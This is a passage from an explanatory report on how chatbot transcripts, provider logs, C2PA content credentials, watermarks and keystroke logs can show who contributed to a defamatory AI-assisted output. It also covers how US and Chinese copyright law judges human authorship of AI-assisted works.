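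Even the number of prompts depends on how one counts. Court records in a related, ongoing dispute in California refer to seven prompts in 15 minutes, according to NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). This appears to be the same session with the discarded prompt included. Whether to include that prompt depends on whether trying something and rejecting it counts as a contribution.

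A log like this might be more useful in a dispute over harm. Six prompts looked like weak evidence because the claimants had to show creative work, which usually takes time. A false accusation takes a few seconds to type, so Brandt would need to find only one line in the log.

The Genoa claimants wanted the session to look as substantial as possible, so they probably didn't leave out any work that would have helped them. An accused user, though, would want his part to look small. If he hands over a transcript that contains the accusation, there is little reason to doubt it, but a neutral one shows only that he typed at least that much.

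### Evidence of what?

Two other Italian courts rejected chatbot answers that a party had offered to support its own argument, but these rulings don't necessarily mean that courts won't consider chatbot transcripts at all. In February 2026, the Court of Ferrara treated a ChatGPT conversation as if it didn't exist (Giancone, 2026). In a patent case before the Turin Court of Appeal, a party used answers from Google and ChatGPT to argue that a technical solution was common knowledge. The court rejected them because they came too late and because nobody had shown that the training data was good enough or that the system could avoid making things up (Ferretti, 2026).

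In both cases, a party wanted the court to rely on what the chatbot had answered. Brandt would instead use a transcript to prove who introduced the accusation. The court would need to know whether the transcript was authentic and complete, but Brandt wouldn't need to show that the chatbot was reliable. In version B, the user would be trying to show that it was unreliable.

In a third Italian case, a civil judgment from Oristano contained a leftover chatbot phrase, "Ti preparo il paragrafo" ("I'll prepare the paragraph for you"), but there was no transcript. The appeal judges held that the phrase didn't prove the judge had delegated the decision, according to L'Italiano's *«Perfetto, ti scrivo la sentenza»* (2026). The phrase is good evidence that a chatbot helped with the wording. A full transcript could have shown more, such as whether the judge told the chatbot which way to rule. But if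 the judge had only asked for a paragraph and accepted the result, the transcript wouldn't show whether the paragraph matched a decision the judge had already reached.

### What the user's copy can leave out

A screenshot of a chat is weak evidence, because anyone can edit the page's text in a browser before taking it. A user can also mislead with an unaltered transcript. He might work out the accusation in one chat, make a neutral request in a new chat, and later disclose only the second. That transcript would be genuine and complete, but it would not show how he developed the accusation. If he used a different company's model to write his prompt, neither company would have a log of the whole process.

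Honest users can also hand over a misleading transcript, because a chatbot usually receives more text than the user types. The provider, or a business building on its model, can put instructions before the user's message. The software may add retrieved web pages or notes saved from earlier conversations. The model generates its reply from all of this text, but the user may see only their own message and the reply.

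Suppose the user in version B can prove that he typed only the neutral line. The accusation could still have come from several places:

- The chatbot searched the web, found a report about another Ida Brandt who really did go to prison, and confused the two women.
- The user had called Brandt a thief in a conversation the week before, and the software had saved this as a note.
- The user's employer, a local newspaper, had set up the chatbot with an instruction to add dramatic background to every story.
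- Nothing in the input mentioned a crime, and the model made up the conviction.

The user's transcript looks the same each time, but different parties contributed to the accusation. With the saved note, the user supplied the accusation himself and may have forgotten it. Amin and colleagues found in experiments that hidden text like this can also greatly change a contribution score.

Business software often loses track of who contributed what as well. The asset development leader for a course-creation tool told He and Do that "since you can edit literally anything, there'd be no good way to track" contributions. Contributions also move in and out of other companies' platforms. One data tool marks AI contributions in colour, but only people working on the draft can see the marks. The designers hid them from the published version, which is the one that could harm someone, to avoid cluttering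 it.

### Running the prompt again

A court with a disputed transcript might try entering the prompt again to see whether the model produces the accusation. This works poorly because chatbots choose their words partly at random. To use invented numbers, suppose the neutral prompt leads to a false conviction once in every 200 runs. The chance of seeing at least one in 20 runs is

1 − (199/200)²⁰ ≈ 0.095

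so an expert who tried 20 times would fail to reproduce a perfectly genuine result about nine times out of ten. It would take nearly 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The provider may also have changed the model since, in which case even 600 runs might show nothing about the original session.

A user whose story has only a one-in-200 chance may still be telling the truth. If 100,000 people send chatbots neutral requests like this, about 500 of them will receive a response containing a false conviction, and disputes will come from those 500. To judge whether this user is lying, the court would need to compare that number with the number of people who typed in a false accusation themselves. Running the prompt again can't provide the second number.

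The test can be more useful when the disclosed prompt produces similar accusations in a large share of runs. That result makes the user's account much more plausible, though someone could still have searched afterwards for a prompt with that effect.

### Honesty before and after the harm

An attribution statement also depends on what the user remembers and is willing to admit. In an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people struggled after a week to identify which ideas had come from a chatbot, which suggests that users should write such statements immediately. Some people misstate their role even when they know what happened. He and Do cite a finding by Draxler and colleagues that people who had AI generate postcards declared themselves the authors, although they didn't feel that the work was theirs. Some thought of the AI as a tool, and others worried that the recipient would value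 the card less.

Programmers at IBM had similar worries. The company expected them to tag code written with its AI assistant, but many were reluctant. IBM Research quotes one of its scientists as saying that some feared embarrassment in front of their peers. A better form can help somewhat. Xexéo describes DAISY, a disclosure form for academic writers, as evidence that structured questions can make disclosures more complete without necessarily making authors less comfortable. But those authors were disclosing AI help with research papers, which is much easier to admit than helping to defame someone.

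The fear of disclosure seems justified. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations that either did or didn't disclose using AI. The tasks included communication, analysis and creative work, and the people judged included professors, supervisors and analysts. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the effect. However, people lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use. It can therefore be rational to stay silent unless discovery is likely.

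A user's incentives reverse once an output has done harm, so statements written before and after the dispute could err in opposite directions. The user's actual contribution may lie between the two, but if the first statement was "all my own work" and the second was "the chatbot did it", they don't narrow the range at all. The earlier statement is still useful because the user wrote it before knowing what they would need to deny.

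### The provider's copy

The provider's logs avoid some of these problems. A user can edit a screenshot but can't easily change a record on the provider's computers. The logs may also include the hidden instructions, the retrieved pages and the original reply, so there would be no need to run the prompt again. Comparing that reply with the published post would show whether the wording changed after the chatbot produced it.

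A provider's log identifies an account, which several people may share. It doesn't record what the user did with another company's chatbot, and there may be no provider log if they ran a downloadable model on their own computer.

The provider also has its own interest in the dispute. A product manager interviewed by He and Do imagined attribution records being used in court to "point the finger at who was responsible" and to clear oneself of wrongdoing. The manager saw this as a reason to build such records, but it is also a reason to be careful with them. A provider could readily produce a prompt in which the user typed the accusation, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has already used a user's prompts in court. A provider would have less reason to volunteer its own hidden instructions if they had encouraged the model to invent details. The user, who has never seen those instructions,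 may not know to ask for them.

Courts can force providers to hand over logs. In the copyright litigation that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. In November 2025 she ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would invade users' privacy. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

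The publishers wanted to know how ChatGPT behaved across many conversations, so they didn't need to know who the users were. Brandt would need a single conversation and proof of who was typing. Her request would expose far fewer strangers, but removing the identifying details would make the log useless to her. She would also have to work out quickly which provider to ask. If the user deletes the chat the day he posts the sentence, and she takes two months to find out why her customers have stopped coming, the log may no longer exist.

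### Who would hand over an incriminating prompt?

Nobody has much reason to volunteer a version A transcript, but Brandt might still learn something from a user's refusal to share a transcript. Users with a version B transcript benefit from showing it. If they all did, and nobody could fake one, only users with something to hide would refuse. Economists call this "unravelling", because each person who discloses makes the remaining refusals look worse.

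The argument is weaker in practice, because innocent people also withhold transcripts. They may have deleted the chat, or it may contain medical or family matters. Suppose 100 disputes are divided equally between the two versions. None of the 50 users in version A discloses the transcript, and 30 of the 50 in version B do. That leaves 70 silent users, of whom 50 supplied the accusation, so silence raises the probability of version A from 50% to about 71%. Silence is therefore useful evidence, but treating it as proof would wrongly blame 20 of the 70.

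Now suppose that transcripts are easy to fake and that 25 of the version A users produce a neutral one. Only 30 of the 55 neutral transcripts, or about 55%, are then genuine. Of the 45 users who remain silent, 25, or about 56%, supplied the accusation. The chance that a user had supplied it was 50% before any disclosure, so Brandt learns little from either a neutral transcript or a refusal.

Even if courts rarely consult the provider's logs, a user is less likely to fake a transcript when the logs could expose it. The user's copy is also a check on the provider. Because the two have opposing interests, a court has good reason to accept a conversation that both produce independently. Both records could still omit something that neither party wants to reveal, or that neither has, such as a session with a different company's model.

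In American civil cases, parties can also compel each other to disclose relevant documents, which can include chat transcripts. If someone destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to him. A user who routinely deleted his chats before he had any reason to expect a lawsuit would probably escape this sanction, because it requires proof of intent.

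## Can records made during production show who did what?

Brandt can use a transcript only if the user or the provider kept it and hands it over. Software can also record how an output is made, as it is being made, and attach that record to the output. Anyone who finds the output could then read its history without asking the user or the provider. This technology is most developed for pictures, so suppose the accusation against Brandt began as a news photograph.

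A reporter for a local newspaper photographs the bicycle shop and opens the picture in an AI editing tool. The newspaper publishes the edited picture, which shows a police car at the door, though none was there. The reporter may have typed "add a police car", or may have typed "make the street look busier" and the model added the car.

### One picture, three signatures

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, an open standard for recording a file's origin and later changes. The standard builds on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Version 2.4 came out in April 2026. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how to apply the standard to AI. If a camera, an editing tool and a newspaper's software all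 follow the standard, each adds to the file's record in turn.

1. The camera writes several *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One gives an action ("created") and a source type, in this case capture by a device. Another contains a *hash*, a short string calculated from the picture's data that almost certainly changes if the data changes. The camera lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs it with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*.
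2. The AI tool starts a second manifest. Its first action is "opened", with a reference to the camera's version as the parent. Its next action is "edited", with a source type for existing material that a generative model has altered. The tool can also mark the rectangle that contains the police car. It then calculates a hash of the new picture and signs with its own key.
3. The newspaper's software opens the edited picture, records a crop as a human edit, and signs a third manifest. The published file contains all three.

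A reader's software can check the signatures and compare the published picture's hash with the one in the newest manifest. It can't check the older hashes, because the reader doesn't have the earlier pictures, but it can still read what the camera and the AI tool signed.

| Question about the picture | What the manifests can show |
|---|---|
| Did a generative model change it? | Yes, if the AI tool recorded the edit |
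| Which part did the model change? | The area around the police car, if the tool keeps track of regions |
| Who asked for the change? | Nothing, unless someone added an identity |
| What did that person ask for? | Nothing, unless the tool stored the prompt |
| Was a police car ever there? | Nothing directly, though the marked area is a strong hint |

Brandt could learn much more from this record than from the picture alone. She could show that a model generated the police car and that the shop looked ordinary in the original photograph. The record is less useful for deciding whether the idea for the police car came from the reporter or the model.

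### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the protected data since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that it doesn't certify that the record's assertions are true, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking it can't reveal events nobody recorded. If an AI tool fails to record its edit, a newspaper's signature will protect the incomplete history just as well as a complete one.

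Some assertions are also second-hand. When an editing program adds an image that has no manifest, it can record the image's source type itself. That entry may well be right, since the program may have called the image generator, but the reader is relying on a record made by the editing program about an image generated elsewhere.

The signer is usually a product, not a person. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, attributes the assertions a program creates to the signer, because the system depends on trust in the signer. In version 2.0, from January 2024, C2PA introduced a list of trusted certificates for hardware and software, and removed identified humans from the data that accompanies assertions. So the record of the shop picture could identify the camera and the editing program without naming the reporter.

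The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) is a draft specification for adding names to production records. It lets people prove that they control a digital identity and state their role in making a file. Some people want creators' identities always attached to their work, but the World Privacy Forum notes that not all creators want this. Someone who films police violence may have good reason to stay anonymous, though anonymity can also protect someone who spreads lies about a shopkeeper.

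Even when the record includes a name, Brandt needs the prompt to tell whether the reporter asked for a police car or a busier street. The standard allows a tool to store prompts, reference images and settings in the manifest as inputs to the model. But C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and advises developers to get the author's consent before including them. A reporter who asked for a fake police car is unlikely to agree to publish that request with the picture.

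The standard also has an optional field for the level of human oversight, but the value in C2PA's example, "prompt_guided", fits both reporters, since each guided the model with a prompt. Counting actions wouldn't help either, because a count gives every action equal weight. Two of the three main actions were human, taking the photograph and cropping it, but the AI's one action added a police car outside Brandt's shop.

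### When the record comes off

Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove its manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Two other techniques can help find the record again.

A *watermark* is information hidden in the picture through changes to the pixels that people hardly notice. It holds much less than a manifest, but it can include a reference number for a manifest stored elsewhere. A *fingerprint* is a code calculated from the picture's general appearance, so it usually stays the same after minor changes. A company can store the fingerprint in a database with the manifest and use it to find the manifest later. The picture doesn't need to contain anything extra, but two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so a person should check the match.

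*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, examines how well the three methods work together. It assumes nearly ideal conditions, in which a company generates and signs the media on secure servers, applies all three methods and stores links between them. It lists 60 combinations of results that the three checks could give after errors and attacks.

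Only 20 of the 60 types of outcome gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed. In 16 of these, the manifest was still attached and its hash matched the picture. In the other four, a watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. Since these are counts of outcome types rather than files, they don't show how often the methods work. A watermark can restore a lost record with high confidence only if the picture's own data is unchanged. If someone has edited the picture, the watermark may still lead to the old record, but nobody can be sure that the record describes the new picture.

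Young and colleagues recommend giving investigators, but not the public, access to low-confidence results. An expert working for Brandt, for example, could compare a stored original with the published picture and see what had changed, which a simple "AI" label wouldn't show.

A watermark without a stored record shows only that someone used a certain model or company's tool, not how much a human contributed. Both reporters' pictures would have the same watermark, and so could a photograph in which AI had only removed a speck of dust. A court would therefore be wrong to treat a watermark as evidence that the AI was mostly responsible.

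### Keystrokes and revisions

The forum post about Brandt is harder to label than a photograph. According to Young and colleagues, secure metadata for text works only in formats that have a place for it, such as Office documents and PDFs. C2PA added support for plain text files in version 2.3, released in December 2025. A PDF's manifest can identify which paragraphs a model wrote, which would be useful for an article with one false paragraph. But someone who copies a sentence from the PDF to a forum would normally not copy the manifest with it.

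Text watermarks don't fill this gap. Young and colleagues say that paraphrasing can defeat all of them and that they work less well on short texts, and the post about Brandt is only one sentence long. *Human, or human-like*, an article on the OECD's AI website written while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, suggests that providers keep a private log of everything their models generate. Software could search the log much as plagiarism checkers search published work, and changing a few words would be less likely to prevent a match than to defeat a watermark. A match would show that the model had produced the sentence, but it wouldn't distinguish version A from version B, because the model produced the sentence in both.

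Another approach is to record the writing itself. A revision history stores successive versions of a document, and a keystroke log can store every key press, deletion and paste with its time. In 2022, Lee, Liang and Yang published CoAuthor, a dataset of 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote with the language model GPT-3. It includes the writers' keystrokes and which of the model's suggestions they accepted. In 2024, Hoque and colleagues presented HaLLMark, a tool that shows writers how they have used a model so that they can track and disclose that use. Similar ideas have since reached ordinary software such as Grammarly, whose Authorship feature sorts a document's text by whether the writer typed it, pasted it or generated it with AI.

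Amin and colleagues recommend keeping records made during production because they narrow the range of histories that fit the evidence. In an invented example, a transcript fits any human contribution between 0 and 0.9. A revision history shows three days of drafts from before the writer opened a chatbot, which narrows the range to between 0.7 and 0.9. The best estimate is the midpoint of the range, so its largest possible error falls from 0.45 to 0.1.

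The improvement disappears if the writer could have copied the drafts from another screen. A keystroke log shows that someone pressed the keys, but not where the words came from. People probably pause and revise in different places when they compose than when they copy, and an analyst might notice the difference. But that would again be evidence about what writers usually do, and a patient copyist could imitate the pauses and revisions. Retyping a long report is tedious, but retyping the sentence about Brandt takes well under a minute, so keystroke logs offer the least protection for short texts.

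Copying text out only helps someone who wants to look like the author. The user in version A wants to avoid looking like the author, and he would only have to withhold the chat, because a log of the forum draft would show one paste from a chatbot, just as it would in version B.

A writing log is more informative when the user changes the text after pasting it. Suppose the chatbot wrote that Brandt "faced questions" about stolen bikes, and the log shows the user replacing this with "went to prison". Neither the transcript nor the finished post alone would show that the user made that change. But the log has to be running before anyone expects a dispute, and few people record their keystrokes when they post on a neighbourhood forum.

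### How often do records survive?

In an audit published in October 2025, the online publication Indicator tested whether social media platforms label AI content. It put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best with AI images, labelling 55%. The only videos TikTok labelled were those from its own AI tool.

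Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October.

Whether a file was labelled correctly depended largely on which company's tool had made it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. So the system can work well when the toolmaker adds credentials and the platform uses them to label files.

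These audits counted visible labels, so they don't show how many files kept their records. A label could be missing because the AI tool never made a record, or because the platform removed the record or read it without displaying it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data, sometimes only for internal purposes. The difference matters to Brandt because she could ask a court to make a platform hand over a record it had kept, but not one that never existed.

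Provenance data may survive more often under new laws. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, and from January 2027 a California law will require large platforms to retain provenance data where technically feasible.

A record can also become useless while it is still in the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State. Checking software accepted the image in January 2025 and rejected it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A lawsuit like Brandt's could also easily outlast a record that stops working within a year.

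### Removing a record on purpose

A manifest is very easy to remove deliberately, since ordinary uploads and screenshots remove it by accident. Watermarks are more durable, but Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed them almost perfectly with very little damage to images or sound. They expect sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat even the best current manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Some laws call for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which their report describes as technically infeasible.

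People can also deliberately evade tools that look for AI content. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one. That result shows that evasion can succeed, but it doesn't measure how often people try. Many users who share something harmful may never think to remove a mark, particularly if they believe what they are sharing.

### False records

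Golaszewski and colleagues tested whether software would accept records that people had made misleading. Their team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, examined version 2.2 of the C2PA standard, several checking tools and C2PA's certification programme, and found several serious weaknesses.

In the best-known case, Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues found that one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The standard made checking for revocation optional, partly to protect privacy.

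The researchers also found that someone could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection. They changed the location on a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location. False dates and locations can be defamatory even when no AI is involved. Suppose police once visited Brandt's shop because a thief had broken in. A genuine photograph of that visit would seriously harm her if someone changed its timestamp to last week.

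C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) calls the credentials "a dependable foundation for establishing authenticity across every media type" and reports more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates. Golaszewski and colleagues call the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. Their tests are better evidence than the membership figures, because wide adoption doesn't show that a record will stand up to someone with a motive to falsify it. Some of the faults can be fixed, and the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of the changes the researchers suggested. However, the researchers say version 2.4 didn't address any of their concerns.

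Even with better software, the person under suspicion may control the device that signs the records. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of an ordinary computer can usually alter the programs on it, including one that writes manifests, so a manifest with a valid signature can still contain false information. They have much more confidence in records that a provider creates and signs on its own secure servers. But in a dispute over harm, the provider, which has its own reasons to blame the user, would then control the evidence.

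A record can mislead even when every assertion in it is true. Young and colleagues discuss genuine photographs with a trivial AI edit, which some platforms might label simply as AI-generated. Someone caught on camera could then cite the label to dismiss the whole photograph as fake. The researchers call this a "reversal" attack because it makes authentic content look synthetic. A reversal can also make an AI image look like a photograph. Showing viewers the edited area and a small copy of the original would help with the first kind by letting them see that the AI had changed nothing important.

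### Which failure matters most?

Accidental loss is probably the most common of these failures, and it harms people the record would have helped. A reporter who asked an AI only to make a street look busier might lose the proof when the newspaper's website compresses the picture. Accidental loss also makes deliberate removal harder to recognise. Suppose that people removed the records from 50 of 100 disputed pictures on purpose and left the other 50 alone. If ordinary handling destroys 60% of the untouched records, 80 pictures have no record, and about 63% of those lost it through deliberate removal. If it destroys only 4%, 52 pictures have no record, and about 96% of those lost it through deliberate removal.

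Deliberately removing a record matters most when the aim is to trace the source of harmful content or stop it spreading, but investigators can usually still look into who was responsible. If the police-car picture has no record, Brandt is no worse off than if Content Credentials had never existed. She can still look for the reporter's original, question the newspaper or ask the provider for its logs.

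False records are the greater danger when deciding who should answer for the harm. A false camera record could persuade readers that police had come to Brandt's shop. A false editing record could blame the newspaper for something the reporter did, or support the reporter's claim that the model had added the police car unprompted. Such records can do more damage the more people trust signatures. Young and colleagues similarly argue that AI detectors' mistakes are likely to be most harmful when the detectors are usually right. This concern is based on the harm each false record could do, because the tests by Golaszewski and colleagues don't measure how often people falsify records in practice.

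Contradictory evidence can help expose a false record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends investigating when a manifest describes a picture as a camera photograph but the picture contains an image generator's watermark. The contradiction doesn't show whether the manifest or the watermark is false, since people can forge watermarks too.

People who plan to do harm can avoid most of these records by choosing tools that don't make any. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no such marks, and they see AI detectors as the main defence against it. They estimate that their own company's detectors are around 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them, but they cite tests in which some detectors caught fewer than 30% of fakes when faced with sophisticated attacks. Production records are therefore likely to be most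 complete for people who didn't expect a problem, such as a reporter who used a model to make a street look busier and didn't look closely at what it had added.

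## How does copyright law decide whether a person contributed enough?

Copyright officials and judges already have to decide whether a person contributed enough to a work made with AI, often without a complete record of how the person made it. Copyright lets authors stop people from copying their texts, pictures and other works, and most countries accept only humans as authors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on how much a person must contribute. The Office registers copyrights, and American owners generally have to apply for registration before suing someone for copying.

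### Ideas and expression

Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, lines, colours or sounds of a work, but not facts or ideas. A painter can stop others from copying her picture of an elephant at sunset, but not from painting their own. To be an author, a person therefore has to determine at least some of the expression.

American courts worked out much of this test in disputes between people. When a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed directions, the courts held that the sculptor was an author and that the directions were only ideas. But a man who had a printer combine a set of maps was the author of the result, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer hadn't changed its substance. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that a work needs only a little creativity for copyright, but that hard work can't substitute for it.

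The Office regards a prompt as similar to the charity's directions. To show why, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper in stormy weather. The prompt also specified the lighting, the framing and "highly detailed wood". Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but not the wood. It also filled in everything the prompt had left open, such as the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone didn't give users enough control to make them authors.

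Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this conclusion. The Office compares it to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over each one. Choosing the best result isn't enough either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that someone who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one that matches the idea doesn't become its author.

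Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagreed, arguing that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. Some commenters pointed out that Jackson Pollock couldn't control exactly where his paint landed. The Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. The Office decides by how much control the person had, even if nobody could have predicted the result.

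This distinction between control and predictability is reasonable, but it weakens some of the Office's own evidence. Different results from one prompt are good evidence that the user isn't determining the details. But some image generators let users fix the "seed", a number that starts the random process, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same image every time. Someone who fixed the seed could produce the same cat repeatedly but still wouldn't have chosen its breed, so identical results wouldn't show that the user is determining the details.

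### Three ways to qualify

The US Copyright Office recognizes three ways a person can be an author of at least part of an AI-assisted work. One is to give the model something they created themselves, if it remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand and had an image generator turn it into a photorealistic picture of a "young cyborg woman". The outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems and leaves were still visible. The Office registered the picture, "Rose Enigma", but only for those visible parts of the drawing. The registration didn't cover the realistic lips or the background lighting.

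Another applicant used an AI painting app to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The Office refused to register the result, "Suryast", because the photograph was not clearly visible in it and the applicant had too little control over what the app did. Both applicants started with their own work, so the outcome depended largely on how much of that work was still visible in the result.

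People who creatively select and arrange AI material also have rights in the arrangement, but not in the individual items. Combining only two or three items is generally not enough. Finally, people who creatively modify AI output have rights in their changes. Midjourney, for example, lets users mark one region of an image and generate it again with a new prompt. The Copyright Office says such tools can give users control over individual elements that prompts alone don't provide, but it decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough.

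In the newspaper's picture of Brandt's shop, the reporter would have copyright in the original photograph but probably not in the police car. Brandt most wants to know whether the reporter typed "add a police car" or the model added it unprompted, but this makes no difference to the copyright, because a request for a police car is only an idea.

### Declaring the AI's part

Anyone who applies to register a work in the United States has to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim ("disclaim" it) if there is more than a trivial amount of it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit about an AI-generated image, bases these requirements on the Copyright Act, which lets the Office ask for any information that bears on the existence or ownership of a copyright.

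The same duty applies to works that don't involve AI. A publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to an old novel must disclaim the novel. A brief statement is enough, and the Office doesn't ask applicants to list their tools or calculate "the precise proportions of the work" that each one produced.

The disclaimer matters because judges presume that a registered copyright is valid and that the facts on its certificate are correct, unless an opponent proves otherwise. If an artist could register an AI image as entirely their own, someone who copied it would have to prove that the artist hadn't made it.

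### A comic book, a machine and a prize-winning picture

Kashtanova had already tested the rules with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from Midjourney. The Office started to cancel the book's registration after discovering that Kashtanova hadn't disclosed the use of AI. Kashtanova described trial and error with "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023 the Office decided that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the selection and arrangement of words and images, but not of the images themselves. It issued a new registration for the human-authored parts.

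*Thaler v. Perlmutter* was a simpler case because the applicant claimed no human contribution, so the courts didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his "Creativity Machine" had created autonomously, and the Office refused. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Some of the Act's terms fit only a human author, such as making copyright last for the author's life plus 70 years and giving certain rights to the author's widow or widower. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

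*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question directly. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair. When he applied to register it in September 2022, he named himself as its only author and did not mention AI. The Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney and asked for his prompts. Allen refused to disclose them, saying that doing so could be like "explaining a magic trick", and gave a general description instead.

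Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four images each time, and he had it generate variations on one he liked. He then touched up his chosen image in Photoshop and enlarged it. An examiner agreed that Allen had added some creative work of his own, and offered to register it if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. Allen declined, so the Office refused the whole application, and he sued in September 2024.

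IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) describes Allen's motion asking the court to overturn the refusal. Allen mainly argues that he clearly exceeded the law's low threshold for creativity. He says that he used more than 600 prompts, with many revisions, to realise a specific picture he had in mind. He compares Midjourney to the camera of Napoleon Sarony, a photographer whom the Supreme Court recognised as the author of a portrait in 1884. He adds that unplanned results are normal in making art, and accuses the Office of trying to "police a creator's methods". He also says that the Office would have to invalidate many existing registrations if it applied its policy consistently.

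The U.S. Copyright Office replies that it questioned only whether Allen had created all of the picture, not whether the picture was creative. Sarony posed his sitter, chose the costume and arranged the light, while Allen didn't claim to have specified the number of people in his picture or the placement of its light sources. The Office compares Allen to a collector who gives an artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It cites Midjourney's documentation, in which 12 images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" had different shapes, eyes and shades of green. The documentation also warned users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake.

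The Office's argument about the sequence of prompts is less convincing. The Office says the record doesn't show that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and that he could only accept or reject each image as a whole. But Allen could learn from each result and change his next prompt, and the variations feature produced new images similar in style and composition to the one he had chosen. That gave him more influence than repeating the same prompt would have. It might still not be enough for authorship, because steering towards an acceptable picture is different from deciding where each figure stands.

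A court could rule for the Office without deciding exactly how much prompting is enough. Allen tried to register the entire picture, so the Office can win by showing that it was entitled to make him disclaim some of it. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the court could only order it to reconsider the application, not to register the picture. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Another law firm, McBrayer, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of that year.

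Even a clear ruling might offer little guidance on newer tools. The Office notes in its brief that the case doesn't concern image models from early 2025 onwards, which let users make some changes to an image in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to move one figure to the left and leave everything else alone has more control than Allen had. In its January 2025 report, the Office left room for a different answer if tools gave users enough control over expression. It also said that progress could instead reduce users' control, for example if systems increasingly rewrote their prompts.

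### The same picture in another country

Other countries set the threshold differently. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image that a man had made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that the court did so because it thought his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his "intellectual achievements". Allen emphasises the same kinds of choices, so a Chinese court that followed this ruling could well find in his favour.

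Chinese courts later made protection harder to win by requiring proof of the creator's contribution. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney images of butterfly-shaped chairs. The designer couldn't recreate them or provide original records of how she had made them. The Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim that year because the claimant had only a later reconstruction of the creative process. A creator who does the same work as the successful 2023 claimant could therefore lose by failing to save the prompts.

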